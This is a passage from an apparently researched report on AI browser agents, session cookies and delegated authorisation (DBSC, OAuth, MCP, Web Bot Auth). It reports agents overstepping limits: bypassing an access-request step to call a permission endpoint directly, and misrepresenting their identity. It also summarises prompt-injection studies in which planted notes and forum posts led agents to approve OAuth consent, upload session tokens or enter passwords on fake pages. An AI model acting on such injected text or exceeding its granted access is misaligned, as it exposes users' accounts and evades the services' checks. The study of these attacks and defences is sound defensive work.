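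A check on the server worked better. Before each run, Hossen gave the server a list of what the user's task had authorised, and the server refused everything else. The agents still sent the unwanted request in all 70 attack runs, but the server rejected each one. It accepted all 73 requests that users had made. Such a check works if the server has the right list, but most services have no way of getting one.

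Even after the server stopped 53 agents at the consent screen, 49 of them told the user in their final report to approve the access herself. A user who trusted her assistant might well have done so, and the server would then have received a genuine click from the account holder.

The 73 out of 73 result came from agents without safeguards reading a direct, prominent note. Hossen also tried a vaguer note in small print on the earlier pages, which succeeded in four of ten runs with Claude Haiku 4.5 and none of ten with GPT-5.4. Some real services ask for the password again before an approval, but his server didn't.

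### When the session itself leaves the browser

An attacker who misuses an in-page call normally loses control when the user closes the browser or logs out. But some effects outlast the session. For example, an outside program that the agent has approved keeps its access until the user notices and withdraws it.

An attacker who copies the session cookie has more freedom than one who manipulates the agent, because the cookie also works on other machines and the attacker's requests no longer pass through a model that might refuse them or warn the user.

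Malla and Siby (2026), in *From Monoliths to Swarms*, tested whether planted text could get agents to hand over the session itself. A user asked the agent to buy a product and, if anything went wrong, to look online for known fixes and apply them. The checkout always failed with a session error. The agent could find a forum post, planted by the attacker, that recommended uploading the session's details to an outside site as a "fix". The details included a login token and cookies that were still valid.

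The researchers ran 288 trials, 72 for each of four models. One agent did the whole job in half of the trials, and several specialised agents divided it in the other half. The table shows how often the complete session details reached the attacker and how often the agent told the user about the attack, with both designs combined.

| Model | Leaked, one agent | Leaked, several agents | Warned the user |
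|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 58% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 75% | 43% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75% | 47% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58% | 67% | 10% |

Dividing the work among several agents made leaks more common with three of the models, most of all with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Malla and Siby suggest that information gets lost between agents. The agent that uploads the file may receive only another agent's request to upload it, without being told that it contains a login. GPT-5.2 leaked less with several agents because they often stopped when one wrongly concluded that it lacked a tool it needed, not because they were more cautious.

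Sonnet 4.6's warnings did not reliably protect the session. Across both designs, it leaked the session in 32% of trials and warned the user in 94%, so it did both in at least a quarter of trials. Warnings were counted in the agent's final answer, which came after the upload. A late warning is still useful if the user logs out immediately and the site cancels the session on its server.

Extra safety instructions stopped all the leaks in four of the eight combinations of model and design, but hardly helped when GPT-5.2 was used with several agents. Having the agents plan their steps first didn't make them reliably safer.

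Stealing a session was easier in the test than it would be on many real sites. The imitation shop returned the session details as a file, which Malla and Siby describe as a convenience. An HttpOnly cookie would be harder to collect. The user had also told the agent to apply fixes from the internet, which is a risky instruction to give anyone with access to her accounts.

In a second test, the agents entered a saved Amazon username and password on a fake login page in 241 of 288 trials. A stolen password can be worse than a stolen session because the password still works after the user logs out.

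Session credentials can also leave the browser without an attacker. Zenity Labs found that Claude in Chrome has a tool for developers that lists the requests a page makes. The list omits headers, which carry cookies, but Zenity Labs warns that it can still expose session identifiers and OAuth tokens to the model, presumably when a site puts them in its URLs. The model runs on Anthropic's servers, so any exposed credentials are sent there as part of the text.

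This risk is greater with tools that copy the session cookie into their API calls, because a cookie written into a command can remain in transcripts, logs and the model provider's records. Each copy may have different readers and a different deletion date. Anyone who finds a copy while the session is valid can use it, unless the site has tied the cookie to the user's device.

### What a low success rate means

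Vendors say their safeguards have made prompt injection much less likely to succeed. When Anthropic began piloting its Chrome extension in August 2025, it reported that attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% with them, across 123 test cases. In November 2025 it reported a success rate of about 1% for Claude Opus 4.5 with newer safeguards, and said this was still a meaningful risk. Anthropic has since released several models, which may do better.

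Hossen's results don't contradict these figures, because his agents had none of the vendor's safeguards and he chose a note that worked. But in his experiment with the added instruction, the same defence let through one attack in ten on one version and seven in ten on the other, which is a reason to ask what a vendor's test pages looked like.

Even a low success rate adds up over repeated attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. At a success rate of 11.2%, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is about 70%. Real attempts aren't fully independent, because a note that fails once will often fail again, but an attacker can change the wording after each failure.

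For a single user, the risk depends mainly on how often her agent encounters an attack. Suppose it reads 50 pages a day and one page in 10,000 contains an injection, a figure invented for this example. The agent would encounter about 1.8 attacks a year. If 1% of attacks succeed, she has a little under a 2% chance of being compromised each year. Many people would accept that risk for a useful assistant, but fewer might if they considered that they could lose their email account.

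Among a million such users, attackers would succeed about 18,000 times a year. They wouldn't need to choose their victims, since one comment on a popular page can reach every agent that reads the page.

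## Cookies that work only on the device where the user logged in

Browser makers are trying to make session cookies useless to anyone who copies them. They started doing this because of ordinary malware, but the defences also affect agents that copy cookies for good reasons.

MITRE, a non-profit US research organisation, keeps a public catalogue of attackers' methods called ATT&CK. Its entry *Steal Web Session Cookie* (2019), last updated in November 2026, links 30 groups, programs and campaigns to cookie theft. A stolen cookie can get an attacker past some multi-factor logins. In the SolarWinds espionage campaign, hackers copied their targets' Chrome profile folders. The browser-cdp skill that Snyk failed also copies a Chrome profile, but does so for the profile's owner.

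Thieves often sell the access they steal, according to Google's announcement *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026). MITRE D3FEND's *Web Session Cookie* warns that a thief with the cookie of an agent's operator may be able to change the agent's configuration or reach private data through its tools.

Neither a browser nor security software can determine why a program is trying to read the browser's cookies. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026) examined the actions by AI coding agents that the company's Windows software blocked during one week in June. Rules against credential theft accounted for 56.2% of the blocks, counted by the number of machines affected. The most common of these rules detects programs that decrypt a browser's stored credentials. In one case, Claude Code triggered it by using a popular browsing skill.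 Sophos considered this almost certainly benign but thought the block was correct.

Sophos doesn't report how many machines it studied or how many agents triggered no alarm, so its figures can't show how common this behaviour is. Sophos expects to adjust some rules for known agents and leave others unchanged. Exempting known agents from this rule would be risky, because the exemption would still cover an agent that was following injected instructions.

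### A key that stays in the computer

Google's main defense against cookie theft is Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC), which ties a session to one computer. A browser has to read a cookie to send it, so it can't hide the cookie from malware with the same rights on the computer. In *Device-Bound Session Credentials*, Birgisson and Monsen (2023) proposed using a private key instead, because the browser can use the key without reading it, so the key can stay in a better-protected part of the system.

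The private key belongs to a pair. It can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't produce one. Rubery, in *Device Bound Session Credentials now available on Windows*, and Helme, in *Everything I learned shipping Device Bound Session Credentials*, describe the process:

1. The user logs in, and the server's response invites the browser to bind the session.
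2. The browser creates a key pair for the session. The private key stays in the computer's security hardware, which is the Trusted Platform Module on Windows and the Secure Enclave on a Mac.
3. The browser sends the public key to the server. The server stores it and returns a cookie that lasts only a short time.
4. When that cookie has expired, the browser holds back the next request and asks the server for a new one. The server replies with a challenge, a fresh value for the browser to sign.
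5. The browser has the hardware sign the challenge. If the signature matches the stored public key, the server issues a new cookie, and the browser sends the request it was holding.

MITRE ATT&CK also recommends short-lived cookies, but with an ordinary session the user then has to log in more often. With DBSC, the browser renews the cookie in the background. Each session has its own key, so websites can't use the keys to track someone across sites.

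### When a copied cookie stops working

Each site that uses DBSC chooses how long its cookies last. Suppose Ines's email provider uses DBSC with cookies that last ten minutes, and at 9:14 a program copies her cookies to another computer.

| Time | Ines's browser | The other computer |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Logs in, creates the key pair and gets a cookie valid until 9:10 | |
| 9:10 | Signs a challenge and gets a cookie valid until 9:20 | |
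| 9:14 | Carries on as usual | Receives the copy, which works |
| 9:20 | Signs another challenge and gets a cookie valid until 9:30 | The copy expires, and without the key this computer can't renew it |

The copied cookie works for six minutes. It could have worked for ten if the program had copied it just after a renewal, and a cookie stolen at a random moment works for five on average. Such a short life makes the cookie useless for resale, or to anyone who finds it in an old transcript or log. But six minutes is plenty of time for software. Craft's agent fetched 25 employees' records in about two seconds.

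The provider could shorten the lifetime to one minute, but the browser would then renew the cookie 480 times instead of 48 over an eight-hour day of constant use. The user's requests have to wait for each renewal, which took 1.2 seconds in one example Helme gives.

Ackerman and colleagues report a significant reduction in session theft since Google began using an early version, but give no figures. The protection also depends on the computer being clean when the user logs in. W3C's draft standard, *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025), says DBSC won't stop an attacker who has already interfered with the browser when it registers the key.

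### Who supports it in late 2026

A session gets this protection only if the browser, the operating system and the website all support it.

| Browser | Status |
|---|---|
| Chrome on Windows | Gradual rollout from version 145 |
| Chrome on macOS | Gradual rollout from version 147 |
| Chrome on Linux, ChromeOS and Android | Planned, with no date |
| Edge | Trial expired in October 2025 |
| Firefox and Safari | No position on the proposal as of February 2026 |

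The version numbers come from Google's *Chrome Enterprise and Education release notes* (2026). Some Macs with a recent version of Chrome still lack the feature. In *Device Bound Session Credentials lands in Chrome on macOS*, Helme found that Google had put his Mac in a control group, where the service that creates the keys was off.

*Intent to Ship* (Chromestatus, 2026) gives the plans for other systems and notes that the developers of the Firefox and Safari engines had not indicated support or opposition. Microsoft's *Device Bound Session Credentials* gives the end date of the Edge trial. Microsoft helped design the standard, so Edge may well adopt it. *Device-bound session credentials*, a Web Platform DX page that tracks browser features, lists Chrome, Edge, Firefox and Safari as lacking support. Its listing for Chrome contradicts Google.

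Google is the clearest example of a website using DBSC. Its *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) announced on 28 May that the protection was generally available for personal and Workspace accounts in Chrome on Windows. It is on by default, and neither users nor Workspace administrators can turn it off. Okta, which runs login systems for other companies, took part in Google's trials. Report URI, the web security service where Helme works, was applying DBSC to 10% of its users.

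Smaller sites may get DBSC through the software they are built with. Microsoft's web framework ASP.NET Core has experimental support for it, which includes the file *SessionCredential.cs*. But Helme's account suggests that sites need to add it carefully. His first version sometimes logged people out because the browser had sent a request with the old cookie during a renewal, and the server mistook this for theft. Two other bugs silently turned protected sessions back into ordinary ones.

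The design could still change. The W3C, the web standards body, has published DBSC only as a first draft, which doesn't imply endorsement. Its technical architecture group would have preferred a lower-level design. In the Chromium discussion, Jeffrey Yasskin summarised the group's concern that fitting the system to its current partners makes it easier for them to adopt but harder to adapt to later needs. Rick Byers, who approved the release, answered that it is easier to correct a design that starts out too high-level than one that starts too low-level.

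If a browser doesn't support DBSC, the site falls back to an ordinary session cookie. Google's *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* describes similar fallbacks in Chrome, for example on unsupported hardware. These fallbacks keep people from being locked out, but they also mean Ines's library and probably most other sites her agent visits still use cookies that work from any computer.

### An agent in the right browser

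DBSC checks that a request comes from the device where the user logged in, so it doesn't stop an agent that calls the API from a page in the user's browser. Suppose Ines's agent, working in her browser, calls her email provider's private API a minute after her cookie expires. The browser signs a challenge, gets a new cookie and sends the agent's request, just as it would if Ines had made the request herself.

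According to the W3C's draft, DBSC won't stop malware on the user's device from accessing the session, because the malware can probably still sign with the key. Malware confined to the user's computer will hopefully be easier to detect, according to the draft. That helps less with a misled agent, because the user installed it and expects to see it working in her browser. DBSC would not have stopped Comet from reading a login code in the user's Gmail and posting it on Reddit.

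DBSC changes only one of the four permissions, what the server's checks let through. The server can't use it to determine whether Ines asked for a request or whether her account is entitled to what was requested. If her library adopted DBSC, her agent could still renew the reserved novel.

If a cloud agent's user logs in through a browser on the agent company's computer, the browser creates the key there, provided the computer has suitable hardware. The session would then work only on that computer.

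As more sites adopt DBSC, developers will have another reason, besides the Ninth Circuit's ruling on Comet, to move their agents from copied-cookie calls to in-page calls. The move is mostly good for users, but services will find it harder to detect agents because the calls will no longer come from an unfamiliar device.

### What legitimate automation loses

Chrome has two other defences that try to keep cookies from leaving the browser. Google (2024) introduced app-bound encryption on Windows to prevent other programs running under the user's login from reading Chrome's cookies. Thieves were also extracting cookies through remote debugging, an interface for inspecting and controlling the browser. Harris (2025), in *Changes to remote debugging switches to improve security*, therefore announced that Chrome 136 would no longer let other programs use this interface on the normal profile.

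These defences also hinder people who automate their own accounts. *[走り書き]Selenium + Chrome 136以降で標準プロファイルを読み込めない* (2025) describes a developer who ran scripts in his everyday Chrome profile to use its logins. After the Chrome 136 update, he had to create a separate profile and log in again there. JetBrains' *Javascript Debugger* explains why the company's tool opens a Chrome window without the programmer's extensions, and tells those who want their usual settings to save them in a separate folder. App-bound encryption also fails for employees whose Chrome profile moves with them between computers, although their company can change the setting.

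A website that uses DBSC will refuse to renew a login cookie that has been copied to a second computer. This affects agentcookie's users as well as thieves, even though the users own both computers and have agreed to the transfer.

Google has since added an official way for a coding agent to connect to the browser its user is already logged in to, described in *Let your Coding Agent debug your browser session with Chrome DevTools MCP* (2025). The user has to turn the feature on, Chrome asks for permission each time an agent tries to connect, and a banner stays on the screen while it is connected. Asking once per connection should cause less approval fatigue than asking for every command.

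Google's *Connect your AI agent to your personal browser with auto-connect* warns that this permission gives the agent access to all the data in the browser profile, including cookies and open tabs. The old workaround, a separate profile, is less convenient but safer because it contains only the logins the user puts there.

Google also has a commercial interest in how agents reach the browser. Its own agent, Gemini, is built into Chrome and can use the page without a debugging connection. Rival agents can run as extensions or use the official connection, but Google sets the rules for both. That is a reason to watch how Google applies those rules, but not much of an argument against DBSC itself, which treats a cookie copied by Google's software the same as any other.

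The best argument for accepting these drawbacks is that neither the browser nor the website can distinguish a cookie copied to help the user from a stolen one. If Chrome let users exempt a program, malware on the same computer would try to get the exemption too. A user who can no longer copy cookies to a second machine can usually log in there instead, which creates a separate session. On many sites, the user can later end that session without logging out anywhere else.

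Logging in on the second machine works less well for a job that runs unattended for months. When the session ends, someone has to go to that machine and log in again, perhaps with a code from a phone. For a site with no official API, there may be no better option.

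## Giving agents their own identity and limited permissions

An agent with its own credential, valid only for one job, could run that job for months without needing a person's session cookie. Token Security, which sells identity management for AI agents, recommends that its customers give each agent its own identity, only the access its task requires, and a record of its actions separate from any person's. In *We Built An Agent That Broke All of Our Security Rules* (The Hacker News, 11 November 2026), the company describes building an agent that by default met none of these conditions.

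Rehearsal is an AI agent that answers questions about Token Security's web application by demonstration. It opens pages, sets filters and fills in forms in the customer's own browser tab. Because it uses the customer's session, it can access whatever the customer can, and the server receives the same cookie whether the customer or the agent is clicking.

### What one company could fix by owning both sides

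Token Security changed both the agent, Rehearsal, and the application. While Rehearsal is working, the application dims and locks the page and shows who has control. The company logs every action the agent attempts, including blocked ones. Rehearsal has fewer rights than its user. It can read dashboards but not change them, leaves secret fields empty, and saves nothing without the user's approval. It navigates by the labels that developers write for screen readers, so it has less need to guess what a button does.

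These measures depend on the agent identifying itself. Token Security wrote both the application and Rehearsal, and Rehearsal reports to the application when it is acting. If a customer sent Comet to the same dashboard, the application wouldn't detect that an agent was acting, and Comet wouldn't recognize which field holds a secret.

Browser makers control only the browser's side of the exchange. Chrome's built-in agent asks a person to approve payments and mass emails, keeps to the sites its task requires, and marks the pages it visited in the user's history. In Edge, Microsoft lets administrators allow agents site by site. But according to Token Security, neither Google nor Microsoft describes a way for its browser to tell the website that an agent is acting. Ines could see in her history that her agent had renewed the novel, but the library's log would still show only Ines.

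Google and Microsoft are also drafting WebMCP, which lets a website publish actions that an agent in the browser can call, each with a label such as "read-only". An agent with this list wouldn't have to discover private endpoints as Craft's does. But the actions still run in the user's session with the user's rights, so an agent that ignored them and called the private API would have as much access as before. W3C's *agentic browsing sec minutes* (2025) record a more thorough proposal, in which browsers would treat agents as separate entities and limit what they see.

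Token Security has advice for companies that don't own both sides, which Playtech's *Un agent AI creat pentru securitate a încălcat toate regulile de protecție* summarises. They should find out which browser agents their staff use, require a person's approval or a passkey before payments and deletions, and ask software suppliers whether their logs distinguish agents from employees. (A passkey is a login key that a person unlocks on her own device, for example with a fingerprint.)

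### Consent, scope, expiry and revocation

Suppose Ines's library sets up an official API that uses OAuth. If she consents, her agent gets an access token for viewing and renewing her loans, much as the printing service got one for photos. The agent can't use the token to cancel a reservation or change her address.

The access token might expire after an hour. For longer jobs, the library can also issue a refresh token, which the agent exchanges for new access tokens without asking Ines again. If she changes her mind, she can remove the agent on the library's settings page, which revokes its access without logging her out or affecting her other programs. Some servers check only a token's signature and expiry time, so they may accept a revoked token until it expires, and a short lifetime limits how long that can last.

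Many organisations don't use any of these measures. In Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy* (2026), Token Security's chief executive, Itamar Apelblat, says that 51% of external actions by the chatbots in the company's research used hard-coded credentials instead of OAuth. A fixed key is the quickest way to get a demonstration working, and the people who set up these chatbots often know only passwords and API keys. About 65% of the chatbots had never been used, but their credentials still worked. The figures come from a company with a product to sell, but the explanation for the hard-coded credentials is believable.

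A scope can also be too broad. "Renew my loans" lets the agent renew Ines's novel even though she mentioned only the atlas. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a narrower kind of permission, prompted by a test of an assistant that was supposed to file access requests. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant skipped the request and tried the permission endpoint directly.

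In the article's proposed design, an employee named Emily asks an assistant to get her viewing access to a dashboard. The system finds the dashboard's identifier, checks that she is eligible to ask, and shows her exactly what the assistant will submit. When she confirms, the system records a permission that specifies the agent, her account, the dashboard and the one allowed action, submitting a request for viewing access. The permission works only once and expires if unused. OAuth's Rich Authorization Requests extension supports this by letting a program ask to perform one action on one resource.

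Narrow permissions mean more confirmations, and people stop reading them when there are too many. If Ines has twelve books out, one screen listing all twelve is better than twelve prompts. She also has to confirm the request herself. Hossen's agents clicked through a consent screen in all 53 runs where no defence was in place, which is why the Biometric Update article recommends a passkey or biometric check for riskier requests. That check would prove a person was there, but not that she understood what she was approving.

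### Recording both the user and the agent

An ordinary OAuth token identifies the program that obtained it, but this information can get lost when one program calls another. Suppose Emily signs in to her company's assistant, which then calls an analytics application for her. If the assistant forwards her credential, its call looks like hers. If it uses a shared administrator account, the log shows the administrator, and nobody can later find out that the call was made for Emily.

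Under OAuth Token Exchange, a standard from 2020, the assistant presents one token that represents Emily and another that represents itself. An authorisation server (the server that issues tokens) then issues a new token for the analytics application. The new token can identify Emily as the subject and the assistant as the actor. The standard's term for this is delegation, as opposed to impersonation, in which the service can't tell the program from the user. In that technical sense, an agent using a session cookie impersonates its user even if she asked it to act.

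Suppose the library supports both token exchange and one-action permissions. Ines has confirmed the renewal of the atlas, which is loan 5521. The novel is loan 5522.

| What the library wants to know | From the cookie | From the token |
|---|---|---|
| Whose account is it? | Ines's | Ines's |
| Who is making the request? | Unknown | Her agent, acting for her |
| What may the request do? | Anything her account can | Renew loan 5521 once |
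| How long does the permission last? | Until the session ends, perhaps weeks | Ten minutes |
| Has another reader reserved the book? | Unknown | Unknown |

If the agent now tries to renew the novel, the server can refuse because the token covers only loan 5521. The token also gives the server a record of what Ines confirmed, which is usually close to what she asked for, whereas the cookie gave it no record of her request.

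If Ines had confirmed both loans, the token would cover the novel too. The server would still have to look up the reservation, because Ines can't give her agent a right she doesn't have.

### The Model Context Protocol

The official connector in the Confluence case uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard whose authorisation rules apply OAuth to an agent's connections. An MCP server is a program that offers an agent tools, such as one for searching a company's documents. According to WorkOS (2026), which sells login software, the agent's application requests access to an MCP server, a separate authorisation server deals with the user, and the resulting token is short-lived and works only for that MCP server.

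Model Context Protocol (2026), the revision of 28 July, requires each MCP server to publish data that the agent can use to find the right authorisation server, where it sends the user to log in. The agent must also name the MCP server it wants a token for. According to another WorkOS article, this prevents a malicious server from obtaining a token meant for a different one.

The authorisation server also has to recognise agents it has never dealt with. Under an older method, an agent could register itself on the spot. The July revision keeps that method only for compatibility and recommends that each agent identify itself by a web address where its maker publishes a description of it. Model Context Protocol (2025) had already recommended using such an address. A published description doesn't stop another program from using the same name, as OpenCode did when it presented itself as Claude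 Code.

Recent additions to MCP give employers a role in authorisation. According to Auth0's *mcp november 2025 specification update* (2026), the November revision added a way to move authorisation from the individual to the organisation. Raj (2026), in *MCP Server Authentication in 2026*, dates a further addition, Enterprise-Managed Authorization, to 18 June 2026. This lets a company's login system give staff access to the MCP servers the company has approved. In the Confluence case, where neither the employee nor the assistant asked for the employer's permission, that system could have acted for the employer.

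Narrow access is harder to maintain during long tasks. If an agent finds partway through that it needs another permission, it can request it, a process called step-up authorisation. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, says that under the July revision agents should keep the scopes they have already requested when they do this. The user doesn't have to approve the same things twice, but by the end of a long task the agent may hold every permission it needed along the way.

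The MCP rules cover the connection between the agent and the MCP server, but not necessarily the server's connection to the application. A developer could build an MCP server for Ines's library, protect it with OAuth, and have it call the library's private API with a stored copy of her cookie. The agent would then have a limited token, but its requests would still look to the library as if they came from Ines.

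### Agents that sign their requests

Web Bot Auth is a proposed way for any website to identify the program sending it a request. Like DBSC, it uses a pair of keys, but these identify the agent's operator, which publishes the public key in a directory on its own website. The agent signs each request and includes a header that points to the directory, so the site receiving the request can check the signature. The signature is much harder to forge than a user-agent string.

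The method suits agents that run on their operator's servers, where the operator can protect the key. If the agent runs on the user's computer, the user could extract the key and sign other software's requests with it. The operator could keep the key on its own server and sign each request there, but then it would learn about every request the agent makes.

A signature also doesn't show that anyone asked the agent to act. If a request arrives with Ines's cookie and a valid signature from an agent company, the library can identify her account and the company, but not whether she asked for the renewal.

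Web Bot Auth was still an unfinished standard in late 2026. Meunier and Major (2026) set out the design in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, a draft they wrote at Cloudflare and Google. In August a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, replaced that draft with its own. The September version is IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026). The group was due to submit its specifications for approval by 30 April 2026, according to *web-bot-auth*, a blogger's guide to the protocol, so the work appears to be late.

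Some companies started using it before it was finished. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for millions of websites, checks the signatures, and OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signs its requests. The blogger's guide also lists an Amazon employee as a co-author of a related proposal for a registry of agents. IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), as the proposal is called, describes agents in the same vocabulary as the documents that MCP recommends, so an agent's maker might be able to write one description for both.

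### What a narrower interface prevents

A service that publishes an interface for agents can choose which operations to include. Yang and Hu (2026), in *The Agent in the Middle*, tested how far this choice protects a service with existing flaws. They collected 44 known vulnerabilities from twelve families of web applications, including online shops and WordPress plugins, and confirmed that each attack worked through the ordinary web interface. They then built three interfaces for agents based on what legitimate users do, without looking at the flaws.

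One interface offered a tool for each documented endpoint and kept the endpoint's original parameters. Another had one tool per task and accepted only the details the task needed. The narrowest interface accepted a question or request in plain language, which a model on the server matched to a fixed list of operations. That model discarded any text that didn't fit the operation's expected inputs.

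In these tests the attacker was the user, who knew about the flaw and asked the agent to exploit it. Yang and Hu ran each attack through the interface, first with a script and then with an agent, to separate the interface's effect from the agent's. They counted a flaw as exploitable if the agent succeeded in at least one of five attempts. The table shows the results for Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5.

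| Interface | Flaws still exploitable, of 44 | Legitimate tasks supported, of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| One tool per endpoint | 42 | 46 |
| One tool per task | 40 | 42 |
| Plain-language requests | 17 | 23 |

The narrowest interface blocked more than half of the attacks, but it did not support 27 of the 50 legitimate tasks. A library could offer agents only search and renewal to prevent a faulty cancellation function from doing harm, but members would then have to cancel their own reservations.

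Lost functions explain only part of the difference. All three interfaces supported 21 of the tasks, which corresponded to 17 flaws. Sixteen of those flaws remained exploitable with one tool per endpoint, but only nine with plain-language requests, mostly because the server's model dropped the harmful input. This suggests that a service can sometimes keep a task available while restricting what the agent sends, though the size of the effect is uncertain with only 17 cases.

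The choice of agent made little difference. With one tool per task, Claude Code and Codex each carried out 40 of the attacks and Grok Build carried out 38. Refusals never prevented a flaw from being exploited. Grok Build failed twice because it mishandled steps, and it made similar errors on legitimate tasks. In one attack, the user tried to get a refund without returning the goods and left out the required earlier steps, but the agent looked up the order and started the return itself.

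A narrower interface doesn't fix broken object level authorisation, because a tool for retrieving orders still takes an order number, which could belong to someone else's order. Yang and Hu therefore argue that the server must check that each request is authorised for the particular record, whichever interface it uses. Of the 15 flaws in their collection that involved authorisation or business rules, 14 remained when the interface had one tool per task. The missing check at Bird's gym was a flaw of this type, and a "cancel reservation" tool would not have fixed it.

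Yang and Hu chose the flaws and built the interfaces, so these percentages don't measure how many real services are vulnerable. They also switched off the agents' other tools. In ordinary use, an agent may still be able to call the private API through the user's browser when the official interface is too limited.

### How much an agent can do alone

The same problem appears in the permission settings of coding agents. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) lists 599 security-relevant outcomes, such as reading a credentials file or deleting a file outside the project. For each setting of three coding agents, it identifies the smallest group that could cause each outcome, drawn from the agent, the user who approves its actions, and a second model that reviews them.

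| Agent and setting | Possible outcomes, of 599 | Possible for the agent alone |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, asking for approval | 597 | 318 |
| Codex, full access | 599 | 599 |
| OpenCode, Build | 537 | 537 |
| OpenCode, Plan | 537 | 537 |
| Gemini CLI, default | 552 | 79 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo | 552 | 545 |

Despite its name, Codex's full-access setting made only two more outcomes possible, but it removed the need for approval from 279 others. OpenCode's Plan setting restricts the agent's file-editing tool, but the agent can still edit files by running commands, so Plan allows exactly the same outcomes as Build. Similarly, giving an agent a token with limited permissions doesn't restrict it if it also has the user's session.

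Chen and colleagues also score each participant. A participant gets 1 for each outcome it can bring about alone, 1/2 for each that needs one other participant, and so on. Its score is the average over all 599 outcomes. When Codex asks for approval, the agent scores (318 + 279/2) / 599, or about 0.76. If the agent starts a second copy of itself, the copy gets the same score and the first agent's score doesn't fall. Adding agents therefore doesn't divide power unless an action needs more than one of them.

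In the library example, this method distinguishes requiring Ines's approval from enforcing the rule on reserved books, two protections that are easy to confuse. With Ines's cookie, the agent can renew the reserved novel alone. If each renewal needs a passkey, the agent can renew it only with Ines's help. If the server also checks reservations, neither of them can renew it, even if Ines approves.

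The measure records only who has to take part, so a user who approves 97% of prompts counts the same as one who reads every line. The separation in Codex is therefore probably weaker than the table suggests.

### Why an agent might prefer not to identify itself

All of these systems require agent makers to identify their agents, which lets a service refuse them. Perplexity had reason to expect that Amazon would refuse its agent. As long as agents can still use a user's session, an agent that identifies itself risks losing access it would keep if disguised.

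A service could refuse identified agents, charge them more, slow them down or favour its own agents. Someone who writes a small script for her own account might have to register it before any large site will accept it. A disabled person whose agent operates badly built pages might have to reveal that she uses one, or lose her access because of a rule aimed at shopping bots.

Services can reply that they are entitled to decide which companies' software operates in their systems, and that anonymity leaves them only crude defences. A site that can't tell agents from people blocks whatever looks automated, including some customers with unusual browsers. A participant in the W3C discussion warned that because agents are uniform, one effective attack could work extraordinarily well against them. A service that knows which product is affected can suspend it until its maker fixes the flaw, and the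 product's users can still log in themselves. A service that can identify agents can also let them read but not buy, instead of allowing everything or nothing.

This reply is convincing when identification gets the agent something in return. If a library offered identified agents a stable interface and a higher request limit, most of them would probably use it, since private endpoints can change without notice. The reply is much less convincing when the service plans to refuse every agent that identifies itself. That policy mostly excludes agents whose makers follow the rules, and the service still has to detect the rest by their behaviour. European law avoided this problem in banking by requiring outside services to present certificates and requiring banks to let them in.

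Users also have conflicting interests in logs that identify an agent's actions. If an agent cancels a stranger's reservation, its user will want a log showing that she didn't do it herself, but if the site's terms ban agents, the same log proves that she broke them.
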